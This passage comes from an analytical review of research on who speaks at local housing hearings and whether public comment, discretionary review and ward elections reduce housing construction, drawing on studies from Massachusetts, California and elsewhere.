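The first part is the drop in support when people consider a particular building instead of a law. The second is the representation gap, which is the difference in support between the towns' residents and the people who spoke. Nobody polled the towns about the projects, so the size of each part is unknown. If 50 percent of residents supported the projects, the representation gap was 35 points, but if 20 percent did, it was only 5 points.

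Hankinson's San Francisco poll suggests that the first part is substantial, because many renters who wanted more housing in the city still favored banning it near their homes. Einstein and colleagues similarly argue that even people who support affordable housing in principle will tend to oppose specific projects near them. Their theory implies that some of the 41 points would remain even if the whole town came to the hearing.

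Other differences matter less. Five to seven years passed between the referendum and the hearings. The coders could also mark a comment as neutral, an option voters didn't have. Dropping the neutral comments raises support at hearings to 19 percent, which still leaves a gap of 37 points. The ballot was secret, so nobody knows how the speakers had voted on Chapter 40B.

The comparison shows that a board member who judged the town's attitude to housing from the hearings would have underestimated support for the affordable housing law, but it leaves open how the town as a whole would have judged the buildings.

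### Would a balanced room still object?

Einstein and colleagues tested whether most speakers object because older men dominate hearings. Neither age nor sex predicted opposition to a project, although women were less likely than men to speak in support. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but only 19.4 percent of Democrats spoke in favor, compared with 12.8 percent of Republicans.

Frequent voters were heavily overrepresented at hearings, but they were less likely than other speakers to oppose projects. If speakers matched the voter file in age, sex, length of registration and voting record, opposition would rise from 63 to about 66 percent, according to a rough calculation from the researchers' estimates.

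That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that newcomers would resemble current attendees with the same traits. A 30-year-old who rarely votes but gives up an evening to discuss a neighbor's building probably has an unusually strong reason to be there. Inviting more people but letting them decide whether to come might mostly attract others with similarly strong reasons. A panel drawn by lot could reach a different view because it would include people who would never have come on their own.

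This has received less attention than the figures on age and sex, but it matters more for reform. Evening meetings, child care and notices to tenants might bring in a crowd more representative of the town. But if people come mainly because they expect a project to harm them, the new crowd could object about as often as the old one.

The Massachusetts data fit that explanation but do not prove it. The analysis of speakers' positions did not include how close they lived to the site or whether they owned their homes, so it could not directly test whether opponents took part because they had more at stake.

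### What happens after people buy a home

Homeowners may speak more because they own a home, or because people who buy homes were already more inclined to speak. Yoder (2020), in *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, tried to separate these explanations by following the same people before and after they bought property. Yoder linked deeds and voter files in California and Texas to more than 7,000 public comments at city council meetings in Palo Alto, Dallas and Houston.

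The method compares the change in buyers' participation with the change among people who did not buy. Suppose 6 percent of future buyers speak at a meeting in a given year and 11 percent do so in the year after they buy. Over the same period, the share among non-buyers in the same zip code rises from 6 to 7 percent. Buyers' participation rose by five points and non-buyers' by one, so the estimated effect of buying is four points. Fixed traits, such as a lifelong tendency to argue with officials, do not affect the estimate because they are present both before and after the purchase.

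Yoder found that buying a home raised a person's chance of speaking at a council meeting in a given year by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 4.7), an increase of about half over the average rate. The increase was more than 16 points in Palo Alto, where housing dominated local politics, nearly double the usual rate, and much smaller in Dallas and Houston. Yoder found no sign of a rise before the purchase.

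These figures cover only the roughly 6,000 people who spoke at least once during the years studied. Fewer than three residents in a thousand did, so the 3.9-point increase in the likelihood of speaking does not apply to the typical buyer. Someone who buys a home may also be marrying, having children or planning to stay, any of which could increase their interest in local affairs. Yoder found that turnout in local elections rose after a purchase, both when comparing buyers with people of the same age and when comparing them with people who later bought homes of similar value. This makes age and wealth less likely explanations, although it cannot rule out every change that comes with settling down.

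Owners and renters also talked about different things. At the same meeting, owners were 7.9 percentage points more likely to use words connected with housing and development, such as "zoning", "traffic" and "character", while renters spoke relatively more about policing. The results support the idea that owning property brings people to meetings. They don't show whether speakers supported or opposed new homes, because Yoder measured which subjects people raised, not their positions on them.

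Homeowners' overrepresentation also varied by city. In Palo Alto, they made up 62 percent of speakers and 42 percent of other residents; in Dallas, 49 percent and 39 percent. Council meetings cover far more than housing, so renters have more reason to attend them than to attend a zoning hearing about a street they don't live on.

### Two buildings that shrank

Counts of comments show little of what happens after people sit down. *Neighborhood Defenders*, a 2019 book by Einstein, Glick and Palmer, begins with a plan to turn a warehouse on Regent Street in Cambridge into four homes. When the planning board considered it in October 2016, members first asked routine questions about basement windows and bicycle parking. Then the neighbors spoke, and all of them objected.

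One neighbor brought handouts arguing that the plan broke the density rules. Another, who had lived on the street for eighty years, said her family had spent more than $100,000 repairing their leaning house, and she feared that demolition would undo the work. Board members then asked for studies of parking and soil conditions, which can each cost more than $10,000. Cambridge's rules required the board to consider what the developer had done to address neighbors' concerns.

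The developer returned three months later with both studies and a smaller plan, which had three homes instead of four and six parking spaces instead of four. The chair praised his efforts to satisfy the neighbors.

The neighbors had no veto, but they had changed the building. Some of their comments were more useful than others. A board would want to know about a leaning house before allowing demolition next door, and a soil study was a sensible response. Removing a home to make room for parking did not address the risk to the foundations.

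In 2015 a developer proposed a larger project in Worcester, with 36 condominiums. Neighbors objected, citing the character of the area and their property values. The zoning board postponed its decision and told the developer to meet with them. He cut the plan to 24 homes, but the neighbors rejected that too, and he withdrew it without a formal refusal from the board.

Einstein and colleagues chose the two cities partly because one would expect weaker opposition there. Cambridge was very liberal and badly short of homes, while Worcester was relatively poor and could use the tax revenue. The detailed minutes let them follow how board members took up the neighbors' points. But like the disputes Frieden studied around San Francisco, the cases cannot show how often neighbors succeed, or whether the boards would have demanded changes anyway.

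*Neighborhood Defense Tactics*, a later chapter of the book (Einstein, Glick and Palmer 2019), also draws on dozens of interviews with officials, developers and activists. In interviews for the earlier article, a suburban planning board member said she would not typically deny a project because of opposition but "would slow it down a lot", and a housing lawyer said that anyone who could delay a development could kill it. Both statements support the account of delay as a practical veto, although the lawyer represents affordable housing developers and will naturally remember the delays that did damage.

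### San Francisco on video

Massachusetts might have been unusual, with its town meeting tradition and strong local control over zoning. Einstein and colleagues therefore surveyed 115 mayors of cities with more than 75,000 people. Sixty percent said a small group with strong views had more influence over housing development than majority opinion did. Only a quarter of the mayors approached took part, and their answers were impressions.

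McNee and Pojani (2021), in *NIMBYism as a barrier to housing and social mix in San Francisco*, watched more than 80 hours of hearings. They selected 20 videos of the city's planning commission from 2018 and 2019, in which about 550 people made more than 720 comments. The commission had no list of speakers' ages or backgrounds, so McNee and Pojani estimated age, sex, race and whether a person was an immigrant from appearance and speech.

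By these estimates, 65 percent of speakers were white, compared with 48 percent of the city's residents, and 63 percent were over 40. Immigrants made up 35 percent of residents but seemed to make up 13 percent of speakers, though this estimate would have missed someone who arrived as a child and had an American accent. Unlike in Massachusetts, men and women spoke about equally often.

The two studies' findings on age also differ. McNee and Pojani found that older speakers were more hostile to development, often because they wanted to preserve neighborhood character. Younger people more often supported projects that included affordable homes, and opposed some that did not.

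Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. The San Francisco researchers guessed ages, chose meetings to cover a range of subjects, and did not separate age from other traits. They also started from the hypothesis that opposition to building was making the city less mixed, which could have influenced how they interpreted ambiguous speakers. But San Francisco also had an organized pro-housing movement, known as YIMBY ("yes in my back yard"). One young speaker in the videos was a regular who belonged to YIMBY Action. If such groups give younger supporters a reason to attend, age could predict a speaker's position in San Francisco but not in a Massachusetts suburb.

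McNee and Pojani could not measure how the comments affected commissioners' votes, a question later researchers examined. But they did see how meeting arrangements could affect who attended. The commission usually met at City Hall on weekday afternoons, sometimes for nearly ten hours, and changed the order of the agenda without notice, so people with jobs could not know how much time to take off.

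In February 2019 it held one meeting later in the day at a school, with child care. About 150 people spoke, far more than at any of the other meetings, and an estimated 65 percent of them were under 40. More people of color attended as well. The location, the hour and the child care all made it easier to attend, and the subject may also have attracted a different crowd, so one meeting is not enough to tell which of them made the difference.

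## What online meetings and machine-read transcripts showed, 2020 to 2026

A common explanation for who speaks at hearings is that retired homeowners can spare an evening more easily than parents of small children or people who work nights. Researchers could test this after the COVID-19 pandemic moved meetings online across the country in the spring of 2020. If inconvenience had been keeping younger people and renters away, more of them should have spoken once they could do it from home.

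### The same towns on Zoom

*Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) returned to the 97 Massachusetts cities and towns from the earlier study of hearing minutes, and collected comments on housing proposals from online meetings held between March and September 2020. Only 87 had posted minutes, and the researchers could match speakers to voters in 76. The resulting sample was 798 people who made 1,078 comments. About 70 percent of the municipalities used Zoom, nearly half let people phone in, and only 6 percent required participants to register beforehand.

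The voter file included property records and an estimate of each voter's race, which the earlier study lacked. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters in general. The share of people over 50 was 22 points higher, and the share of white people was 13 points higher.

The boards also heard much the same opinions as before. Online, 13 percent of comments supported the proposed housing, 61 percent opposed it and 26 percent were neutral. In 14 of the 36 towns the researchers compared, nobody spoke in favor. When they grouped speakers by homeownership, race, sex or party, support was no higher than 21 percent in any group. Homeowners were less likely than other speakers to support a project, a difference the earlier study could not test for.

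The attendance rule suggests why online meetings might change so little. In the example of the forty neighbors, a renter expected to gain only $2.50 by attending and would still stay home if Zoom cut the cost from $100 to $20. Zoom would bring in people who expect to gain between $20 and $100, such as residents a few streets from the site who are mildly worried about traffic, so easier access could add opponents as well as supporters.

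But the researchers could not separate the effect of the online format from the other events of 2020, because nearly every town moved online at once. The pandemic hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents especially hard and gave parents more child care to do, so the people whom online meetings were supposed to help had less time to attend. Many residents probably did not know that they could take part online. On the other hand, that year's protests over racial injustice may have drawn more people into local politics.

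Einstein and colleagues concluded that practical barriers are not the main reason for unequal participation. Their evidence is good reason to doubt that moving meetings online will fix the problem by itself, but it doesn't cover every practical barrier. A three-hour meeting takes just as long online, for example, and the researchers suggested that shorter meetings might help more.

Lakewood, Colorado, also removed the wait by letting residents read the documents and comment online during the week before a meeting. Lakewood reported that participation rose by more than 800 percent over three years, and that participation by people under 35 reached 100 times the earlier in-person level, according to *online public meetings* from ICMA, an association of city and county managers. If both figures count the same thing and the total grew about ninefold, people under 35 must have been less than a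 tenth of participants before. The figures don't show whether the new participants resembled the city's residents or what they thought of new housing.

### Twenty-five thousand council meetings

Martin and Venugopal collected a much larger set of recordings from California, covering more than 75,000 hours of 25,414 city council meetings held in 115 cities between 2015 and 2024. The cities have about half the state's population but include few small towns.

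The process was mostly automated. A speech-recognition program turned the recordings into text, and a second program separated the voices and numbered them. A large language model then searched the transcripts for speakers' names, which usually come up when speakers introduce themselves or the clerk calls on them. It also classified speakers by whether they worked for the city. Another program searched the city's voter registrations for the names of members of the public who spoke, allowing for misspellings. Matching the voters' addresses to property tax records then indicated who owned a home.

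Two research assistants checked the model's labels by reading transcripts and labeling 1,300 speakers themselves. They agreed with the model 87 percent of the time on whether a speaker belonged to the government or the public. Both the assistants and the model found a name for 960 speakers, and the last names were identical for 74 percent of them. Some mismatches were harmless, such as "Rocha" against "Orlando Rocha". In 125 cases the names were completely different, usually because the model had given one speaker another person's name. Swapping the names of two public speakers at the same meeting does not change the speakers' average age, but it would make an analysis of who said what unreliable.

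The model also produced names for 128 speakers for whom the assistants found none, and some of these names may be made up. According to the main text, fewer than 2 percent of such names matched a voter, but the appendix lists 22 matches among the 92 names with more than one word, or 24 percent. The smaller figure may be a share of all 1,300 speakers, since 22 is 1.7 percent of them.

The matching program found a voter for roughly 70 percent of the public speakers' names. It matched 55 percent of the names that another program classed as African in origin and 68 percent of those classed as white and non-Hispanic. By that classification, leaving out the unmatched names raises the white share of speakers by only about one point. Wrong matches probably have the opposite effect, because they replace speakers with more or less random voters, which makes the speakers look more like voters in general.

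| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Registered Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

About one registered voter in a thousand spoke in a given year. Speakers were 4.5 years older than other voters, and the white share was 16 points higher among speakers. By comparison, in the 2022 election the white share was 6.9 points higher among people who voted than among all voting-age citizens. The gaps in age, race and sex were in the same direction in nearly every city. Cities where more people spoke tended to have larger age gaps, and their race gaps were no smaller.

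The homeownership gap at council meetings was about 4 points, compared with 25 at the online housing hearings in Massachusetts. This is probably because councils discuss all city business, including policing, parks and budgets, which matter to renters as much as to owners. The property records were also less complete for the six largest cities, so the figures may miss many renters.

Martin and Venugopal estimate that an agenda devoted entirely to land use would draw about five more speakers than one devoted entirely to infrastructure, with about the same share of homeowners. This is some evidence against the theory that owners come to protect the value of their houses. But the estimate covers everyone who spoke at the meeting, so the people who spoke on the land-use items could still have been mostly owners.

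People who spoke at more than one meeting in a city were 26.5 percent of speakers but made 62.4 percent of the appearances. These shares imply about 4.6 appearances per repeat speaker. The paper gives an average of 16.9, perhaps because it counted frequent speakers once for every appearance. Repeat speakers were older and more often white and male than one-time speakers, but no more likely to own a home.

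Residents may still feel represented by commenters who are unlike them. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 72 people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle before and after they used a tool for finding and reading council comments. The share who agreed that commenters advocate for issues that they, the respondents, care about rose from 49 to 62 percent. Participants could search for subjects that interested them, so they may have read more comments from people who shared their concerns than they would have heard at a meeting. The question was also about public comment in general, so answers might differ for a dispute over apartments.

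### When cities ended remote comment

The California data allow a better test of online access than a comparison of 2020 with earlier years. Before the pandemic, a typical council meeting had three or four speakers over 65 and two or two and a half under 40. Both numbers fell sharply in March 2020. By the middle of the year, the number of younger speakers had returned to its old level, while the number of older speakers had settled at about two and a half. Remote access may have helped younger people take part, or fear of the virus may have kept older people away.

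To separate the two, Martin and Venugopal looked at what happened when remote access ended. Of the 115 cities, 96 had let people speak live by video or telephone, and 61 of those stopped at different times between January 2021 and 2024. On February 6, 2024, for example, San José began limiting spoken comment to people in the room, after callers repeatedly disrupted meetings, some with hate speech. The San José Peace & Justice Center's *SJ City Council Should Not Ban Public Input via Zoom* argued that the city should have found a way to cut off the disruptive callers instead.

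Like Yoder's study of home buyers, the test compares changes over the same period, here between cities that ended remote comment and cities that still allowed it. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. City clerks gave mostly administrative reasons for the timing, such as an expired software contract or a new reading of the emergency rules. Population, income, race and education explained almost none of the variation in how long cities kept remote access, and the number of speakers followed similar trends in both groups before the change. Cities that ended remote comment because of disruptive callers may be a problem, because if some of those callers were counted as speakers, their disappearance would look like a loss of public participation.

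Ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers by an estimated average of 1.8 per meeting, compared with about 16 speakers before the pandemic. If the change had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time (p = 0.33). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5.5 speakers to a gain of 1.8. The paper's abstract states that eliminating remote options reduces the number of speakers, a firmer claim than this result supports. Adjusting for agenda topics raised the estimated loss to 2.4, which was also not statistically significant.

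The researchers also found no significant change in the speakers' average age or in their mix by sex, race or party. But the confidence interval for age runs from a fall of 2.3 years to a rise of 4.7, so ending remote comment could still have widened the age gap considerably. The researchers did not report results for homeownership, so we cannot tell from this test whether remote meetings brought in more renters.

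The average may also combine opposite effects in different cities. After remote comment ended, the average age of speakers fell by 3.6 years in cities where it had been 53 or older and rose by 5.9 years in cities where it had been lower, although the increase was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06). Martin and Venugopal suggest that in the first group of cities, remote access had helped older people who had trouble traveling, while in the second it had helped younger people with jobs or children.

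That is plausible, but dividing the cities by speakers' age could produce some of the same pattern. A city may land in the older group partly because its speakers were unusually old for a while. Its average age would then tend to fall back toward normal even if the meeting rules stayed the same, and a young city's average would tend to rise. The comparison would not fully remove this drift, because the researchers did not divide the comparison cities the same way. Doing so would be a useful check.

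### Why California speakers leaned toward building

The two Massachusetts studies found that most comments on new housing were hostile, but comments in the California transcripts were slightly supportive on average. Martin and Venugopal had a language model score 96,604 comments on land use from −1, for clear opposition to development, to 1, for clear support. The average was 0.14. About 25 percent of the comments scored 0.7 or higher, and 14 percent scored −0.7 or lower. If supportive comments in Massachusetts count as 1, neutral ones as 0 and opposing ones as −1, the average was −0.48, both in person and online.

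Part of the difference comes from who counts as the public. The California software counted everyone except city officials, including developers, their architects and their lawyers. Martin and Venugopal warn that this probably makes residents look more favorable to development than they are.

By a rough calculation, developers' comments could account for the lean toward building in California, but probably not for the whole difference between California and Massachusetts. There were about 13 comments per agenda item. If developers' comments all scored 1 and everyone else was evenly divided, developers would have to make 14 percent of the comments, or about two per item, to produce an average of 0.14. That seems quite possible, since an applicant and an architect might both speak. But if everyone else was as hostile as the speakers in Massachusetts, developers would have to make about 42 percent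 of the comments, or more than five per item.

The meetings also covered different subjects. The Massachusetts researchers counted only comments on projects of more than one home and excluded zoning code changes. The California land-use category includes rules on short-term rentals, building standards and small second homes on existing lots. If residents are like those Hankinson surveyed, a council debating a citywide rule may hear more support for building than a zoning board would hear from the same people about one site.

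Most public comments at council meetings are about subjects other than housing and land use. In *What does the public want their local government to hear?*, Ge, Krupnikov and colleagues (2025) collected 1,559 comments from 2023 council meetings in 15 Michigan cities, chosen to reflect the state's mix of city sizes and political views. They labeled 913 comments from seven of the cities by hand and used software for the rest. Among the hand-labeled comments, 15.4 percent concerned housing and 6.7 percent concerned zoning and land use. A comment could have both labels, so at most about 22 percent concerned either subject.

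Even the housing comments were often about something other than a proposed building, such as affordability, homelessness or the treatment of people with criminal records. One speaker in Lansing asked the council for an ordinance giving former prisoners a fair chance at renting a home. Of the 141 hand-labeled housing comments, 135 came from Lansing, Jackson and Ann Arbor, and none came from Cedar Springs. At one Ann Arbor meeting in December 2023, 45 of the 51 comments were about a ceasefire in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ge and colleagues did not record whether speakers favored new homes, so their study cannot show which state is more typical.

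Differences between the places may matter too. Organized groups such as San Francisco's YIMBYs may bring more supporters to meetings in California. The 97 Massachusetts municipalities did not include Boston, while the California sample contains all of that state's largest cities. The difference in years is a weaker explanation, because California's average was already between 0.17 and 0.19 from 2015 to 2021, which includes both sets of Massachusetts hearings, and it declined slightly in 2022 and 2023.

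Speakers in California and Massachusetts had similar complaints. In California, strong opponents of development used words about traffic twice as often as strong supporters did, and words about crime more than twice as often. Supporters talked more about affordability, and both sides mentioned parking equally often. Traffic was also the most common objection in the earlier Massachusetts hearings.

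The scores are less certain than the rest of the California data. Martin and Venugopal report hand checks of names, agenda items and votes, but none of whether the model judged a speaker's position correctly. In Massachusetts, human coders counted a worried remark about traffic as opposition. The model might have scored the same remark close to zero. If people coded a few hundred California comments by the Massachusetts rules, counting developers separately, they could find out how much of the disagreement between the California and Massachusetts results is about housing and how much is about method.

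## Whether hearings change what gets built: studies from 2019 to 2026

A planning board can listen to forty neighbors object to a building and then approve it anyway. If boards usually did this, the speakers' age and homeownership would have little effect on housing. It is harder to establish whether comments change decisions than to establish who speaks, because nobody can send the same project through approval both with and without a hearing.

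### Comments and votes in San Francisco

For his doctoral dissertation, *Local Government Institutions and Housing Politics in the United States*, the political scientist Alexander Sahn analyzed two decades of minutes from the San Francisco Planning Commission, which McNee and Pojani had watched on video. The minutes included more than 30,000 public comments. His later journal article, *Public Comment and Public Policy*, covers about 42,500, according to *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. Sahn found the address, age, sex and ethnicity of roughly half the commenters in public records.

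Commenters differed from the city's population in age, race and homeownership, and they were less representative than regular voters. People who lived near a site were more likely to comment on it, especially to oppose it. Hankinson's survey had already shown that homeowners like a building less when it is close to them. Sahn adds that closeness makes people more likely to act on their opposition, so a hearing overrepresents the residents who like the project least.

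The commission was more likely to approve projects that drew more supportive comments and less likely to approve those that drew more opposing ones, and the two relationships were about equally strong. California YIMBY reports that approvals also matched the views of white commenters and neighborhood groups more closely than those of other commenters.

This correlation does not prove that the comments influenced anyone, because a project's faults may both draw objections and justify refusal. Suppose a commission ignores comments and considers 50 sound projects and 50 with a real fault, such as a dangerous driveway. It approves 90 percent of the sound projects and 50 percent of the faulty ones. Neighbors notice faults too, so 80 percent of the faulty projects meet heavy opposition, compared with 20 percent of the sound ones.

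| | Faulty projects | Sound projects | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy opposition | 40 | 10 | 29 | 58% |
| Little opposition | 10 | 40 | 41 | 82% |

Projects with heavy opposition do 24 points worse, although no comment changed a vote. Comparing projects of the same size in the same neighborhood would reduce this problem, but commissioners see details in the drawings that no dataset records. The data could also understate how much support helps, because a developer who expects to lose may work hardest to bring supporters.

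A better test would use something that changes how many people speak but is unrelated to the project's merits. San Francisco may offer such a test, since its commission sometimes reordered its agenda without notice. If an item slipped from the third hour of a meeting to the ninth, some objectors would have gone home, and researchers could compare its outcome with those of similar items heard on time. The comparison would fail if the commission tended to leave the most disputed projects until last.

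A zoning plan can advance even when most public comment opposes it. In 2025 San Francisco's planning commission heard ten hours of comment on Mayor Daniel Lurie's plan to loosen zoning in many neighborhoods. Of that comment, 75 percent was opposed, by the count in *Mayor's Zoning Plan Advanced on a Close Planning Commission Vote*, from the newsletter of Telegraph Hill Dwellers, a neighborhood group. The commission then advanced the plan by 4 to 3, as Chan (2025), a city supervisor who testified about her concerns, told her constituents. *Planning Commission passes Lurie plan over strong community opposition*, a report by the local news site 48 Hills, says the mayor controlled four of the seven votes, and all four went to the plan. The three commissioners appointed by the Board of Supervisors voted no.

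Knowing who appointed each commissioner was enough to predict the vote. But the plan set rules for many sites, and a commission might give more weight to neighbors when it considers a single building. The plan also still had to go to the Board of Supervisors, and Chan was already negotiating amendments with the mayor's office, so comments that didn't stop the plan could still change it.

Sahn and another political scientist, Tyler Simko, have asked why politicians would listen to such an unrepresentative group. In a conference abstract, *Public Commenting and Accountability*, they suggest that commenters may be among the few voters who know enough to punish an official for a decision. The Massachusetts speakers fit that description in one respect, since they voted far more often than other registered voters.

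To test the idea, the researchers go back to people who commented at public meetings and measure whether they remember their own position, the officials' decision and whether the two agreed. They then compare these answers with the commenters' opinions of incumbents and their plans for the next election. They also count how often commenters openly threaten to withdraw their support. The explanation requires most of these links to hold, since a commenter who has forgotten the decision can't hold anyone responsible for it. The abstract describes the design but reports no results. In San Francisco the pressure would also have to work indirectly, because the mayor and the supervisors choose the commissioners.

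In a dissertation using decades of permits from hundreds of cities, Sahn found that when a mayor was running for reelection, the city permitted less housing in the months before the vote. The dip was larger in cities with more homeowners. Some of the homes not permitted before the vote may only have been delayed until after it. The finding is also more about fear of voters than about hearings, since a mayor can worry about homeowners' votes without hearing any of them speak.

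### What discretionary review costs in Los Angeles

Researchers can also compare projects that need discretionary approval with by-right projects, which do not. But by-right projects are usually smaller, and small buildings might get permits sooner under any system. Los Angeles's Transit Oriented Communities (TOC) program made a fairer comparison possible. From 2017, it lowered parking requirements for housing near transit and raised the size at which a project needed discretionary review, so some large projects could proceed by right.

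*Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen, Gray and colleagues, 2023) compared about 350 apartment projects that received permits between January 2018 and March 2020. After adjustment for project and neighborhood characteristics, by-right projects got their permits 28 percent faster. Their approval times also varied less, which matters to a developer who has to tell a bank when construction will start.

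The table's project counts by type come from the American Planning Association's *Discretionary vs. By-Right Approval*, and its median times come from *By Transit, By-Right* (Manville, Gray and Phillips, 2022), an earlier brief on the same research.

| Type of project | Number | Median days to approval |
|---|---|---|
| TOC, by right | 40 | 434 |
| TOC, discretionary | 50 | 487 |
| Other, by right | 84 | 492 |
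| Other, discretionary | 178 | 731 |

In the published article, discretionary review was associated with a delay of 60 days for TOC projects and 248 days for other projects, compared with by-right approval. If delay costs a developer $1.6 million a year, as in the earlier example, those delays would cost about $263,000 and $1.1 million.

The program also streamlined the review of TOC projects that remained discretionary, and these took about as long as ordinary by-right projects. So a vote by officials does not have to add eight months. Much of that delay may come from repeated reviews, appeals or environmental studies, or from the kinds of projects that stayed outside the program. The smaller gap is based on only 90 projects, so it should be treated with some caution.

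Developers could often choose their approval route, and those with simple sites may have preferred to build by right. Manville and colleagues acknowledge some selection bias of this kind. Their data also include only projects that eventually got a permit. This leaves out any application that objections stopped during review, which makes discretionary review look less damaging than it was.

Faster approval could increase construction by letting developers finish existing projects sooner and by making more projects worth starting. Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, estimated both effects from the timelines of all multifamily projects that Los Angeles permitted from 2010 to 2022. They calculate that if approvals became 25 percent shorter and less uncertain, finishing existing projects sooner would alone raise the rate of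 housing production by 11.9 percent. Including new projects raises the estimate to 33.0 percent, according to the abstract quoted in *Approval timelines really matter for housing* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the gain would come from projects that developers don't currently start. That part of the gain is less certain because it depends on predicting how developers would respond, so Gabriel and Kung treat the 11.9 percent as a lower bound.

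Land prices give a more direct measure of what approval is worth to developers. Some landowners in Los Angeles County get building plans fully approved and then sell the land with permits ready to issue, so the buyer can start construction at once. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber 2026) uses the extra price of this land to estimate what developers would pay to avoid the approval process.

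They collected listings from 1995 to 2024 for 95,724 parcels that were vacant or had a building likely to be torn down. Of these, 5,092 were listed both with and without permits, so the researchers could compare price changes on parcels that gained permits with price changes on parcels that stayed without them, much as Yoder compared home buyers with people who did not buy.

Soltas and Gruber found that permits raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent on average. The premium was $48 per square foot, or $240,000 on a lot of 5,000 square feet. They estimate that permitting explains about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in the city. Land with permits was also more likely to have a finished building within four years of its purchase. The rate was 35 percent for similar projects without permits and about 10 percentage points higher with them. For this result,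 they could not compare the same parcel with and without permits, and the effect on whether a building was ever finished depended more on which other characteristics they controlled for.

The 50 percent premium covers much more than hearings. Los Angeles has a discretionary planning stage, with appeals to commissions that hold public hearings, followed by a technical stage in which staff check the plans against the codes. Soltas and Gruber measured the cost of both. Planning review is mandatory for projects of 50 or more homes and for any project that requests a variance, but smaller lots were more often sold with permits, and some of the buildings on them may have spent months in technical review without facing a hearing. Neighbors' comments can therefore account for only part of the premium, and the land prices do not show how much.

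### When council members answer to one neighborhood

Changes in how towns elect their councils provide better evidence on whether officials allow less building because they listen to the people near a site, a question on which the Los Angeles studies offer little. In at-large elections, the whole town votes for every council member, while in ward or district elections, each area elects its own. If a proposed building would annoy one street and slightly help everyone else, the member for that street's area has more reason to oppose it than a member elected by the whole town.

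Council members in ward systems often defer to the member whose ward contains the project and expect the same in return. This custom, sometimes called aldermanic privilege, can give that member a near veto without changing the written rules.

Mast (2022), in *Warding Off Development*, compared changes in building permits in 238 towns that switched from at-large to ward elections with changes in towns that kept at-large elections. The data covered about 2,500 towns between 1980 and 2018. After a switch, towns permitted 1.75 fewer homes a year per 1,000 residents, a fall of about 20 percent. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 31 percent. Permits for single-family homes and for apartments fell by similar proportions.

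Towns chose whether to switch election systems, but rarely because of housing. Many switched because at-large elections kept racial minorities off the council, and some had lost or feared a lawsuit. Before the change, permits followed similar trends in towns that switched and towns that didn't, then dropped quickly in those that switched. The year-by-year estimates are noisy, however, and Mast treats them as a check, not as his main result. He found that with fairly small departures from parallel trends, the estimate for the final period would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero.

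The drop was much larger in richer and whiter towns. Towns with below-median incomes lost about 0.8 permitted homes per 1,000 residents, while those above the median lost about 4.7. This fits the idea that well-off residents are better at using local power to stop building.

Legal pressure under California's Voting Rights Act of 2001 pushed more than 100 cities into district elections, so local views on housing had less to do with the switch. Hankinson and Magazinnik (2023), in *The Supply-Equity Trade-Off*, found that these cities then permitted less multifamily housing. The decline was concentrated in segregated cities where large minority groups had previously held few council seats. This pattern differs from the one Mast found nationally.

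Hankinson and Magazinnik also mapped where new homes went in six cities over eight years. At-large councils had directed a disproportionate share of new housing into minority neighborhoods, and district elections ended this. They argue that white neighborhoods could already protect themselves, and that the reform gave other neighborhoods the same power. After the reform, the cities distributed housing more fairly but permitted less of it. Arnstein wanted residents of neighborhoods like these to have power over what happened to them, and district elections gave them some, but the drop in permits hurt, among others, low-income people who needed a cheaper home.

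These two studies have the strongest designs of those discussed here, but neither tests the effect of hearings. The switch changed which voters each council member answered to, but the towns could hold the same hearings as before. Mast also cannot tell whether members blocked projects in their own wards or the new councils passed stricter zoning for the whole town. If stricter zoning caused the fall, fewer homes would be built even in a town where nobody came to a hearing.

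Mast measured the effect of increasing local control, so his results don't prove that reducing it would raise construction by 20 percent. He warns that this inference assumes the effect works equally in reverse. Strict zoning adopted by a ward council, for example, might outlast the ward system.

*Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compared cities where a Democrat had narrowly won the mayor's office with cities where a Republican had. The winner's party had no effect on housing supply, which the paper presents as support for the view that cities follow the median voter. If they do, a hearing full of residents who don't represent the city should have limited influence. But party might also make no difference because mayors of both parties listen to the same homeowners.

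De Benedictis-Kessner, Jones and Warshaw (2023) used a similar method in *How Partisanship in Cities Influences Housing Policy* and found that Democratic mayors did increase apartment building. The effect appeared mainly where city councils had less power over land use, which fits Mast's evidence that council members can hold back construction.

### Why almost every vote passes

Martin and Venugopal found that 87 percent of council votes in the California transcripts were unanimous and only about 1 percent failed. By comparison, about 10 percent of recorded votes in recent Congresses had no votes against. One might expect more close votes and refusals if neighbors had great power over councils.

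Councils often approve a batch of routine items with a single vote, which might have inflated the share of unanimous votes, but counting each batch once lowered that share only slightly, to 85.5 percent. Final decisions were unanimous 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for procedural votes. Land use caused slightly more disagreement than most subjects. The shares that Martin and Venugopal report imply that about 81 percent of land-use votes were unanimous and that a single member could have tied or changed the result in about 7 percent.

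These figures make it hard to believe that neighbors regularly defeat projects in dramatic council votes. They are weaker evidence of how often projects fail. The 1 percent refers to motions, so when a council votes to reject an apartment building or postpone it for another traffic study, the motion has passed. Planning commissions and zoning boards also settle many disputes that never reach a council.

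Developers may also change or abandon a project before anyone votes, as happened with the Worcester condominiums. Soltas and Gruber cite surveys of California planners suggesting that developers often abandon proposals during review. A city can therefore lose many homes even when its board approves nearly every project it votes on.

Suppose a city has 100 sites where a building of 40 homes would be profitable if no neighbor could object. Developers don't apply to build on 30 of the sites because they fear a long dispute, and they withdraw applications for another 10. The board votes on the other 60 projects. It refuses one and approves 59, but only after developers have cut 30 of those to 30 homes each.

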